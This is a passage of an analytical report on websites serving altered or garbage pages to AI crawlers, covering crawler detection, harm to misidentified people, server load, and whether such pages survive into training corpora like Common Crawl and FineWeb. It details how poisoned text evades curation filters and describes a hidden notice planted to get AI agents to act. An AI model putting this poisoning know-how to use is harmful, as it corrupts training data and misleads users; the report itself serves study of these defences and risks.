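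Crawlers that control real browsers can pass these checks. PatronView's owner found that an "alarming number" of the bots in the April flood passed Cloudflare's challenge. Nagy told Open Source Security that some crawlers use malware to control browsers on ordinary people's computers. A single request from one of these crawlers looks the same as a request from the computer's owner.

Over a longer visit, a visitor's typing and mouse movements can reveal that it is a program. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a fake website and had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Cloudflare's free blocking tools fully stopped only one agent, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier, which used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, distinguished the agents from one another and from the students almost perfectly.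 For example, the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever the agents clicked.

The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed or mistaken detections, fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task that it hadn't seen in training. Adding details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, raised the score above 0.93. Even then, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to do its best, and a server can't track a visitor's mouse for a minute before sending the first page. A crawler that reads one page and then changes address will have left before the minute is up.

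### Hidden links and marked links

A site can include a link that people can't see and treat anyone who follows it as a crawler. AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare's maze of decoy pages, also checks how deep a visitor goes. Cloudflare says no real human "would go four links deep" into AI-generated nonsense, so it adds visitors who do to its list of known bots.

This is plausible, although Cloudflare published no data to support it. But Cloudflare also describes the pages as convincing and based on scientific facts, and a curious person might read four pages like that. People are better protected by the fact that they should never see the first link. Going four links deep shows that a visitor is automated, but not that it is collecting training data. The site also has to recognise the same visitor four times, which is difficult when a crawler changes address after every page or two. Corbet considered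 trap links for LWN and decided that catching one machine among thousands wouldn't make much difference.

malmedal (2025), in *Honeypots*, a comment thread under Corbet's article, suggested a way round this. The trapped machine will report the links it found to the rest of its network, so other machines will come for the same links and give themselves away. Iocaine works on this principle. Every address in its maze contains a string of characters that appears nowhere else on the site:

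1. A crude crawler asks for a real page, and Iocaine recognises it by its name or its missing header.
2. Iocaine sends a page of garbage with about a dozen links, all containing the string.
3. The crawler's operator adds these links to a shared list of pages to fetch.
4. Another of the operator's machines, perhaps a real browser on a home connection, asks for one of them.
5. Iocaine finds the string in the address and sends more garbage.

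Iocaine doesn't need to store a record of either machine or have any other information about the second. Nagy described a five-hour wave of requests that only this test detected.

The string proves that the address came from the maze, but not that a crawler is requesting it. Somebody could share a maze link in a chat, and a friend could click on it. Mistaking the friend for a crawler does little harm, because there was never a real article at that address. The string doesn't protect real articles, because their addresses don't contain it and so can't expose the disguised browser when it requests one. Nagy thinks that operators can't afford to run real browsers all the time and mostly send them to links that cruder crawlers have collected. That may be true, but Nagy also says that bots start with addresses found on other sites or in search results, and those lead to real pages.

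Nagy says that 99% of the requests reaching the server come from trapped bots, and that four simple checks get rid of 99% of bots. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the maze raises the first by leading bots to make many of those requests, and the second leaves out any crawler that Nagy has mistaken for a person. Nagy doesn't count the people caught by mistake, but considers it a bug if a user ever sees the maze. The iocaine documentation sets a slightly more cautious goal of no effect on legitimate visitors "(or at worst, very little)".

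### Tracing a crawler through a chatbot

A site's logs don't show which company ends up with a page. Seiden and colleagues found a way to learn this from the chatbots, using canary tokens, details planted in a text to trace its readers.

The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them in differently for each visitor. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers defined a visitor as a combination of a declared name and a network. Returning visitors always got the same details. The researchers recorded 4,042 visitors across all the sites.

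After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot said that Alice came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second crawler. A single match would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, so they didn't count a single detail from a single site. Two independent matches would both happen by chance about once in a million times.

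The researchers could trace the sources of 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing from the sites. Ten of the 18 gave details that the sites had served only to the search crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these arrangements were public, such as Claude's use of Brave, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of text collected by Googlebot was not. The visits came from networks that the researchers linked to Google and Brave, so chatbot companies weren't impersonating the search engines' crawlers.

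Even perfect detection may therefore not be enough for a site owner who serves altered pages. Owners usually want search engines to have the real page, but if Googlebot gets it, a chatbot may get it too, even if the site has sent that chatbot's own crawler into a maze. Withdrawing the page later doesn't reliably help. The researchers took half of the sites offline and added a robots.txt refusal to the others, and 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning details from both groups, while only Duck.ai stopped returning details from either.

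The study was small, with 20 sites and questions sent from one American university. It could miss any crawler whose details never surfaced in an answer. Its two-month window mainly captured live retrieval, so it provides little evidence about which crawlers collect training data. The method is also far too slow to decide what to send a visitor, since the result comes weeks after the visit.

### How many people get an altered page

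Suppose a site receives one million requests a day, and its detector recognises 95% of automated requests and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. At these rates, which are only illustrative, the number of mistakes depends heavily on the mix of human and automated requests.

| | 99% of requests automated | 50% of requests automated |
|---|---|---|
| Human requests | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Altered pages sent to crawlers | 940,500 | 475,000 |
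| Altered pages sent to people | 100 | 5,000 |
| People's share of altered pages | 0.01% | 1.04% |
| Real pages sent to crawlers | 49,500 | 25,000 |

A reader's risk of getting an altered page is 1% per request on both sites. The first site's owner could still truthfully report that only about one altered page in 9,400 reaches a person, compared with one in 96 on the second site, because the first site has fewer readers. The first site's detector also misses so many crawlers that they receive five of every six real pages it sends.

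The results are worse at the rates Van Boxem and colleagues measured. People would get 300 altered pages a day on the first site and 15,000 on the second, where those pages would make up about 4% of all the altered pages served.

Mistakes will affect the same people repeatedly, because a detector classifies visitors by traits such as their browser and IP address. Someone who has turned JavaScript off may get only altered pages, while most readers will never get one. If the mistakes were random, with a 1% risk per page, a person who opened 20 pages would have an 18% chance of getting at least one altered page.

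The table also treats every automated visitor as unwelcome, so it would count blocking a feed reader as a success. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Blocking LLM crawlers without JavaScript* tried to subscribe to the blog under discussion, but its crawler trap blocked their feed reader.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

When a site openly blocks people, they at least know something has gone wrong. The blog Wandering Thoughts shows visitors who fail the header test a page titled *Your browser is suspiciously without a Sec-Fetch-Mode header*, which explains why they are suspects. Another of its pages, *You're using a suspiciously old browser*, invites people to email the owner if the block is a mistake. That page now has a note for users of Inoreader, a feed-reading service that had been showing them the block page. The owner had to learn of the problem before adding the note, and the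 visible page made that much easier.

A visible check doesn't guarantee a successful appeal. In NANOG's *Captchas on Cloudflare-Proxied Sites*, a cloud provider reports that for about a month its users had to solve puzzles to reach sites protected by Cloudflare. The provider could see what to complain about, but Cloudflare told it to ask the sites, and the sites told it to ask Cloudflare.

A person who receives an altered page without notice may not realize that the site has mistaken them for a crawler. The harm depends on the page. Iocaine's gibberish is obviously wrong, though the reader may assume the site is broken and leave. A decoy page about volcanoes on a cooking site is puzzling but not misleading. A flawed copy of a recipe is the worst case, because the reader has no reason to doubt it and may act on the error.

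An owner can't easily fix this by adding an explanation, because a crawler's operator could read it too. According to Low Entropy, a website with an experimental bot trap, the difficult part of building a trap is catching fewer humans. Keeping the trap secret makes that harder, because the humans it catches can't report it.

There are many documented cases of people being wrongly blocked or challenged, but there seem to be none of these tools wrongly serving a person garbage. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people who read a plausible false page wouldn't know to report it, and the site would log the visit as a fooled crawler.

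### Programs that fetch a page because a person asked

Some visitors are hard to classify even when the site can identify them. For example, when someone asks a chatbot to check the oven temperature in a recipe, the chatbot may open the page. The ai.robots.txt list includes ChatGPT-User, which does this, alongside crawlers that collect training data. But OpenAI argues, in discussing robots.txt, that a person asked for the page, which makes the program more like a browser.

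The distinction is weaker still for agents that run inside the person's own browser, such as Claude for Chrome. Wang and colleagues note that these agents share the person's IP address and send an ordinary browser name. An agent can identify itself with a cryptographic signature using Web Bot Auth, but this is voluntary, and several agents in the study don't use it.

Detectors built to choose between "human" and "bot" often mistake AI agents for humans. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four of them on sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers recognised every agent session, even when the agent replayed real people's mouse movements. However, all the sessions used the same automation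 software, and the telltale signs came from that software, not from Claude. An agent that controls its browser another way might not show them.

Drosera tries to identify agents by testing whether visitors understand what they read. It hides a notice in each page asking automated visitors to register with a code unique to each visitor. A simple crawler just collects the links, while an agent may read the request and comply. Trent concedes that an agent that reads the notice and does nothing looks the same as a careful scraper.

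Whether sending an altered page to an agent is a mistake depends on what the site's owner objects to. If the owner only wants to stay out of training data, it is a mistake when the agent reads a recipe to answer a question and keeps no copy. An owner who doesn't want AI systems to read the site at all would not consider that a mistake. The server can't tell whether the agent's operator will keep a copy, so an owner who objects only to training has to guess.

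In either case, a person may be waiting for the answer. Trent points out that an agent caught in a trap is usually acting for someone who doesn't know what it is doing. If the site openly refuses a request for a recipe, the agent can tell that person it couldn't read the recipe. If the site sends the recipe with the wrong oven temperature, the agent will probably pass it on, and the person will never see the page it came from.

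## Whether altered pages reduce the load on a website

The most modest reason to serve altered pages is to save the website's resources, which doesn't depend on any model training on the pages. The argument is that operators disguise their crawlers better when they are refused, but don't notice when they are served garbage, which takes little computing power to serve. The crawlers should then spend their time on garbage instead of requesting pages that take more computing power.

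### What a page of garbage costs

Gergely Nagy, who develops Iocaine, showed Open Source Security live statistics in January 2026 from a cheap rented server with two processor cores. The server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots in the maze. Iocaine was using about 26% of one core, or about one millisecond of processor time per request (0.26 ÷ 260). The total processor load was higher, because the reverse proxy that passes requests to Iocaine was using much of the remaining capacity.

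How much this saves depends on the page that the garbage replaces. The real pages on git.kernel.org, which publishes the Linux kernel's source code and every change to it, take a lot of processor time to produce. Ryabitsev (2026) reports in *Creepy crawlies* that at any moment 14 to 16 of the site's 90 cores are used only to turn old changes into web pages for scrapers. About two million requests a day reach this stage, so each one takes roughly 0.65 seconds of processor time (15 cores × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2 million), about 650 times what Iocaine needed. The ratio is very rough because the machines are different and Iocaine's figure leaves out the proxy, but garbage would clearly take much less processor time than these pages.

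Serving altered pages to suspected crawlers would save very little on a blog made of static files, because generating a page of garbage takes about as much computing power as serving a static file, according to the iocaine documentation. Other tools of this kind may use more. PC Gamer reports that Nepenthes comes with a warning to expect "significant CPU load".

Generating text with a language model takes far more computation than generating Markov text. The very small model in the blog post about serving "slop" took about a second per page, roughly a thousand times as long as Iocaine. To keep up with Nagy's traffic, it would have to generate 260 pages simultaneously. Cloudflare generates the pages for AI Labyrinth in advance because generating them on demand could slow its customers' sites. With Poison Fountain, somebody else's server produces the text, but the site owner's server still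 has to relay every page.

### Whether refusing crawlers backfires

Nagy began serving garbage after some bots that had received error messages came back better disguised. According to the iocaine documentation, bots given plausible pages also send requests at a steadier pace. Another operator, replying to Ryabitsev on a social network, wrote that unidentifiable visitors from random addresses "pretty much disappeared" once known crawlers started getting endless garbage, and that the effect had lasted two months.

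Crawler operators changed tactics each time git.kernel.org blocked them, but that doesn't show that serving garbage would have prevented these changes. When the site banned crawlers by name, they came back under the names of ordinary browsers. When it banned their addresses, they spread across whole networks, and when it banned the networks, they began to arrive from millions of home and mobile connections. The operators may well have made these changes because thousands of sites were blocking them, in which case one site serving garbage instead wouldn't make much difference.

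Some of Nagy's own experience also counts against the claim. Nagy was already serving garbage when the five-hour wave arrived that only the maze's marked links exposed, so garbage hadn't stopped somebody from improving the disguise. Nagy also once sent suspected bots a script that froze their browsers, which is much more hostile than an error message. If hostility reliably made bots worse, this should have backfired, but they went from about 100 requests per address to about five.

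### How long a crawler stays in a maze

When Zhang and colleagues tested a crawler in Iocaine's maze, it found an average of 4.37 new addresses with each request and used up one. After 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were waiting in its queue.

The queue would have kept growing as long as the crawler ran, but the crawler's operator decides when to stop it. With a limit of 400 pages per site, the crawler would have made only five more requests in the maze than the 395 it needed to finish an ordinary site. With a limit of 1,500, it made 1,105 more. A limit caps the extra requests even if the operator doesn't recognise the maze or know that mazes exist.

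The site's owner has to answer those extra requests too, and gains only if the crawler reaches its limit before it has fetched all the real pages. Suppose a site with 395 real pages adds a maze, and a crawler with a limit of 1,500 requests makes 1,200 of them there. It fetches 300 real pages, so the server generates 1,200 garbage pages to avoid serving 95 real ones. If each real page takes as much processor time as one on git.kernel.org, this saves about a minute. On the blog made of static files, the server does almost four times as much work as it would without the maze.

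Many crawlers don't seem to have effective limits. The best evidence is git.kernel.org, a kind of accidental maze. It holds about 922 copies of the Linux source code, each with the same 1.48 million changes, and generates a page for any change in any copy. That comes to nearly 1.4 billion pages, almost all duplicates. Ryabitsev says scrapers are working through the copies, even though anyone can download the entire history with a single command. Operators who don't notice they are collecting the same page 922 times probably won't notice Markov text either.

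### Whether a maze attracts more traffic

The bots in Nagy's five-hour wave sent about 4,000 requests a second to a server that could answer only about 600. At one point the server had 20,000 connections waiting, and it was offline for a few hours. The bots were looking for images, and all the addresses they requested came from the maze.

The load fell when Nagy stopped serving garbage and instead set the reverse proxy to cut the connection whenever it detected the string that marks the maze's links. Iocaine's processor use fell to about 2% of a core, because the proxy no longer had to package each request, send it to Iocaine and read the reply. The proxy still used about one and a half cores. Nagy switched off logging at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from cutting connections. Nagy later went back to serving garbage, partly to collect more data on the bots.

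This is one operator's account of one server, and nobody knows what the bots would have done without the maze. They couldn't have requested the maze's addresses, but they might have requested real images instead. A programmer quoted by chmaynard in *How a Nonsense Maze Trap Revealed LLM Training Scrapers* had a better result. Requests to that programmer's maze grew to 99.9% of the server's traffic, but total requests didn't increase.

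Whether a maze reduces the load on a website depends largely on whether crawlers visit it instead of the real pages or in addition to them. If serving a garbage page takes a 650th of the processor time of a real page, a maze could attract hundreds of times as much traffic as it diverts and still save processor time. If both take the same time, the maze adds to the load whenever it attracts more traffic than it diverts. An owner could test this by switching the maze on and off in alternate weeks and comparing the total load, though bot traffic is so irregular that the test would have to run for a long time.

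One of Corbet's readers at LWN suggested sending bots to a separate "sacrificial" server with limited bandwidth, so that they couldn't slow the site for anyone else. Another replied that this server would cost money too, and that the bots would go back to the real one unless it used up their resources. The first reader agreed and said the idea would reduce the problem but not solve it.

### Blocking and rate limits

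Blocking can greatly reduce the load as long as crawlers use recognisable addresses. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool that searches a server's logs for machine-like patterns and blocks the address ranges behind them. Over 20 days of traffic, the final blocklist cut the estimated workload by 94%.

That estimate treats every request as an equal load on the server, and it doesn't show how many people the list would have blocked. The paper puts bots at 80% to 95% of the traffic. If the true share was 95%, the list may have blocked hardly anyone else. If it was 80%, a 94% cut means the list also removed at least 70% of the legitimate traffic (14 of the remaining 20 percentage points).

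Blocking is much less useful against crawlers on home connections. When asked why git.kernel.org didn't block its scrapers or serve them garbage, Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, replied that each address makes three or four requests and never returns. An address has therefore stopped sending requests by the time it looks like a scraper. Iocaine's marked links wouldn't solve this, because they don't identify a visitor who requests a real page, and at git.kernel.org those requests put the most load on the server.

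Rate limits have the same weakness, though they worked reasonably well for LWN. Corbet combined them with server changes that removed performance bottlenecks. The scraping continued, but readers stopped noticing delays. In a later post, he reported that 1.3 million addresses had hit LWN within a couple of hours and that the server was "holding up reasonably well".

LWN managed this without serving garbage. The server changes also worked whether or not LWN could recognise a visitor as a crawler, which isn't true of a maze. Ryabitsev is trying something similar at git.kernel.org by switching off features, which leaves fewer pages to crawl and gives anonymous visitors fewer actions that put a heavy load on the server. Human visitors lose those features too.

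Asking crawlers to slow down doesn't seem to work. Nagy says that even the ones that identify themselves ignore the standard "too many requests" reply and come back the next second.

### Proof-of-work challenges

A proof-of-work challenge makes a visitor's browser use processor time to solve a puzzle before it can load a page. The best-known tool for this is Anubis, which sits in front of a website and challenges each new visitor. The browser has to find a string that, when combined with the visitor's IP address and a value from the server, produces a hash beginning with a certain number of zeros. A hash is a string that a computer can calculate easily from any input but can't work backwards from, so the browser has to keep guessing. Each character of the hash has 16 possible values, so difficulty 4, which requires four zeros, takes 16⁴ (65,536) guesses on average, and each further level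 takes 16 times as many.

Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, gives rough estimates of what this costs:

| Difficulty | Average guesses | Time in a dedicated program | Time in a browser | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds | 1–5 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5–15 seconds |

The person's wait is longer than the calculation because the browser also has to load the puzzle page and then load the real one.

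At git.kernel.org, Anubis worked very well for a few months, until bots began solving its challenge at difficulty 4. The site raised the difficulty to 5, which worked for a few more months until the bots solved that too. By August 2026, the challenge was still stopping about 66% of roughly six million daily requests, but 33% were getting through. Under assumptions Ryabitsev calls generous, only about 2% of the traffic is legitimate.

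The puzzle probably takes too little processor time to deter a serious operator. If every request that gets through required a new solution, a dedicated program could solve a day's two million puzzles in about 11 hours on a single core. Solving them all in browsers would keep about 46 cores busy. The dedicated program would use far less processor time than git.kernel.org uses on the resulting pages, while the browsers would use about three times as much as the site does. The operator may not be paying for that time anyway. Corbet pointed out, when explaining why LWN hadn't adopted Anubis, that scrapers often run on other people's computers, so their operators have little reason to care about the extra processor time.

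*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) therefore recommends using proof of work alongside methods that identify bots, and notes that Anubis's own documentation recommends the same. Anubis briefly delays everyone it challenges and shuts out people whose browsers don't run JavaScript. A maze, by contrast, doesn't affect most readers, but anyone mistaken for a crawler doesn't get the page at all.

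### The operator's costs and the energy bill

Some owners would accept no reduction in their own load if the altered pages cost the crawler's operator money. At one stage Nagy was serving about 30 million garbage pages a day. That is a lot for one small server, but only 0.06% of the 50 billion daily requests from AI crawlers that Cloudflare reported in March 2025. The developer of Nepenthes accepted in an interview with 404 Media that these crawlers are "massively scaled", but argued that the ones caught in a maze are still using up resources. They are, but a single maze is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on a large company's budget. That would take a great many mazes, and if they became expensive enough to notice, the company's obvious response would be to limit how many pages its crawler requests from a site.

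Corbet objects to mazes partly because of the electricity they use, but the amount used by the website itself is small. If a busy core draws 10 watts, Nagy's two cores running at full load all year would use about 175 kilowatt-hours. Zakaria estimates that ten million Anubis challenges a day would use about 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year on visitors' devices, as well as 230 years of people's time. That estimate covers many websites, so it doesn't show that Anubis uses more energy per site.

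The energy used by a crawler's operator is harder to estimate, because operators don't publish how much they use to download, store and filter a page. A maze could save energy overall if it kept crawlers away from pages that take as much energy to serve as git.kernel.org's. But if it holds a crawler that would otherwise have finished and left, both sides use more energy, which is the intention if the site's owner wants to waste the operator's resources. Cutting the connection avoids most of this waste, but it also reveals to the operator that the site has spotted the crawler.

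## Whether altered pages get into training data

An altered page can change a model only if it reaches a training corpus. For that to happen, a crawler has to fetch the page, and the crawler's operator has to store it. Extraction software then has to treat the altered text as the page's main content, and the curation filters have to keep it.

The likelihood that altered pages get into training data matters to site owners who want to introduce errors. Owners who only want to keep their real articles out get what they want even if the altered pages are left out too.

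### A formula for the odds

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for a different attacker, one who posts comments on other people's websites. The formula multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an attacker can put text on it. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from one of Common Crawl's archives and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To test whether planted text would be captured, they replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text, without posting anything on real websites. Extraction software kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. General quality rules then passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, language tests passed 40.4% of those, and a trained quality classifier passed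 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages that entered filtering passed all three stages.

The chance that a page picked at random would carry the attacker's comment into the corpus is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 100 pages into the corpus, the attacker would have to try about 74,000.

The 0.13% figure is probably too high, because not every comment section accepts comments from strangers. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the figure to about 0.03%.

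The first term doesn't apply to site owners, who can put whatever they like on their own pages. Without it, an altered page's chance of getting into the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so a site would need about 2,500 altered pages to get 100 in. This is only a rough guide, because both figures come from short comments on otherwise ordinary pages, and the filters' decisions depended mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their natural comments passed at 7.2%, not much above the 5.5% for pages with planted ones, and having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds didn't noticeably raise the pass rate. When a site alters the whole page, the result depends much more on the altered text.

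The formula also leaves out the site owner's wait for a crawler to visit, because the researchers began with pages that Common Crawl had already fetched.

### Getting fetched

Some training crawlers will fetch almost anything. For *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026), Silvers built a website for a fictitious company, with tens of billions of possible pages, and neither blocked nor slowed any visitor. The site served a billion requests in five months. GPTBot made about 151 million of them and ClaudeBot about 63 million. A crawler that Silvers attributes to Alibaba's Qwen made 248 million, and at one point it overwhelmed the server. The site assembled its pages from lists of ready-made content, so a company that kept them all would have an enormous amount of repetitive text, but nobody outside the companies knows what they kept.

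Common Crawl is more selective: it takes a sample of pages, and the number from each domain depends on the domain's rank, according to Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, replying to a question from Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*. Common Crawl also matters more than any single company's crawler because so many developers start from its archive. It cites a Mozilla Foundation report that 64% of 47 language models had used a filtered version of that archive.

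The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality. To score a site, Common Crawl counts the links on the shortest path between it and every other site, divides 1 by each count, and adds up the results. A site four links away from 100 million others scores 25 million. If a spammer builds 1,000 fake sites that link only to one another, none of them can score more than 999. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, this makes the measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, which bases a site's importance on the importance of the sites that link to it.

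Altered pages on an established site therefore have a better chance of getting into training data than pages on a site built for the purpose. They may also crowd out the site's real pages. The documentation for Nepenthes, as quoted in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025), says the maze's links will "flood out" a site's real addresses. If Common Crawl takes a limited number of pages from a domain, and most of the addresses it knows there belong to a maze, it will collect mostly gibberish and few real articles. Nobody seems to have tested this.

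Many mazes probably never get into Common Crawl, because its crawler obeys robots.txt. An owner who disallows the maze in robots.txt to protect compliant search engines also keeps Common Crawl out. The maze then catches only crawlers that ignore robots.txt, and their operators don't publish what they store.

### What Common Crawl has stored

Zhang and colleagues searched the archive for altered pages. They collected 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and discarded news articles, code repositories and the like, which left eight that people had disclosed as serving generated pages. They then downloaded every archived page from those eight and checked its contents.

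Three of the eight had output in the archive: Poison Fountain's own feed, a Nepenthes maze, and a blogger's maze of Markov text. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured pages from them 704 times and stored 564 distinct documents. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495 of these, and Poison Fountain supplied 14. The blogger's maze supplied only 55 from 179 captures because it reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses (one page turned up at 13 of them).

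The other five had none of their text in the archive, for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another returned only a "too many requests" error. A third generated its text in the visitor's browser, using code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive has the page without the text. Adverts have the same problem. The study of planted comments also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts.

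The 564 altered documents make up about one in 23 million of the pages in the six crawls. Common Crawl reports between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages for each crawl, or about 12.8 billion altogether. The true number of altered pages must be higher, because the researchers could only check addresses that somebody had disclosed. When they also checked two websites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in their data had mentioned, they found another 4,353 documents. The count also leaves out older captures. Common Crawl (2026) says its crawler returns less and less often to pages that don't change, so a maze page that it fetched in 2025 might not appear in 2026.

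All these pages came from websites run by the people who made the tools. Poison Fountain is supposed to spread through other people's websites, but the one independent installation among the eight addresses had no record in Common Crawl. The archive may well include undisclosed installations, but nobody has yet found a Poison Fountain page there from a volunteer's site.

### How much of Poison Fountain's output is wrong

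Poisoned text doesn't work if it happens to be correct, so Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Three researchers each read 322 documents from the feed, looking for four kinds of defect: a programming command that doesn't exist, a real command used wrongly, a false factual claim, and broken logic. By majority vote, 219 of the documents (68.0%) had at least one defect.

The rate was similar for code (66.5%) and prose (69.6%). Broken logic was the most common defect in prose, at 62.7%, and 41.8% of prose documents stated an invented fact. One recommends a feature of Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist. In code, 57.9% of documents misused a real command and 56.7% had broken logic.

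This leaves about one document in three in which the researchers found no error. A developer who trained on the whole feed would get some usable material along with the rest.

### What the filters keep

The researchers then ran the tools' output through four public curation pipelines. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM process web text, and StarCoder2 processes code. DCLM's pipeline ends with a strict quality classifier.

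StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files and 95.3% of files from The Stack, an already filtered collection. With one or two thousand files in each sample, the gap between 93.6% and 95.0% could easily be chance. Filtering also barely lowered the share of audited code documents that were defective, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

This is the paper's most worrying result for AI developers, but it assumes that Poison Fountain's code gets into public repositories. StarCoder2 gets its code from those repositories, not from web pages, so serving the code to a crawler wouldn't be enough. Somebody would have to upload it, which at least one tool already automates, but that is a different activity from serving altered pages. Code that arrives through a web crawl would normally go through filters designed for web text, and the paper doesn't report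 how much of Poison Fountain's code would pass them.

For prose, the results varied widely between pipelines:

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
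| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's prose passes FineWeb considerably less often than ordinary English web pages do, and passes C4 about as often. It has a higher pass rate than the full set of real pages because both pipelines keep only English, and only 28.1% of the unfiltered real pages were in English. Of the real pages that passed the language test, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. The DCLM column is little help in judging poison, because that pipeline rejected nearly everything, including almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted.

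A single rule about what words look like accounts for 97% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain's prose, and it removes genuine technical documentation even more often, so FineWeb's lower rate doesn't mean that it is finding errors. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 prose documents in the audit, and 23 of those 27 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to conclude that filtering made the data worse, but it shows no sign of improvement.

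The pipelines removed most of the text from the mazes. The Iocaine pages had no article text, so the result may not apply to an Iocaine site that serves paragraphs of Markov text. Nepenthes does produce paragraphs, and the pipelines still removed at least 93% of them.

Far more of the blogger's maze survived filtering, although its text is also Markov gibberish. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt its page format, filled it with text from their own Markov generator, and changed one property of the format at a time. FineWeb kept between 0% and 91.9% of the pages, depending on the format. A maze can therefore succeed or fail at this stage because of design choices its maker never thought about, and no single survival rate can describe mazes in general.

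### One page in FineWeb

At least one page is known to have made it into a corpus. The released version of FineWeb uses Common Crawl data up to June 2025, including two crawls that together contain 36 captures of the Nepenthes maze. When Zhang and colleagues ran the maze's 2026 captures through FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. If the earlier captures survived at the same rate, FineWeb should contain about one of them (36 × 0.03 = 1.08).

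The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found exactly one match, the page about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. Its timestamp agrees with the Common Crawl capture to the second, so it almost certainly came from there. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

Finding one page when 1.08 were expected is only weak support for the predicted rate, because the result would also fit rates several times higher or lower. If each page had a 3% chance, the search would find exactly one page 37% of the time and none 33% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, it would still find one page or none about 11% of the time. The page's presence does show that gibberish from a public maze can pass every filter and end up in a corpus that developers download and use.

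It doesn't show that the page affected a model, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train any. It also doesn't show what would happen at a company like OpenAI or Google, whose pipelines are private and may include much better checks. Ars Technica cites an earlier report by a Microsoft director that all the companies had developed countermeasures against poisoning. OpenAI told the site that it was aware of efforts to disrupt AI crawlers. Outsiders can't use either statement to estimate what share of altered pages gets into training data.

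### Why the filters miss errors

Curation filters have to process billions of pages, so they measure properties that software can count with little computation, such as a document's length or how often it repeats itself. Changing the oven temperature in a recipe from 180 to 280 degrees leaves all of these counts the same.

One of the comments generated for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* claims that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The page with this comment made it through the whole pipeline, including the quality classifier.

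A classifier trained on examples of good and bad pages can score poisoned text highly if that text shares the style of the good pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's prose a higher score than real FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14). Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prose reads like technical documentation. When they applied DCLM's classifier on its own, it accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. It also accepted 89.7% of Iocaine's output, which was little more than lists of links, but in the full pipeline earlier filters remove those pages before the classifier scores them.

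The problem extends beyond Poison Fountain. The researchers ran three sets of poisoned data from earlier academic work through the filters, each alongside a clean version of the same documents. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned version survived.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably remove most of what a maze produces but leave many fluent falsehoods in place. The test used a small model instructed to paraphrase, and a stronger one instructed to correct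 mistakes might remove more of them. Comparisons between brands are also harder to judge false than claims about a version of Python that doesn't exist.

### What developers can do

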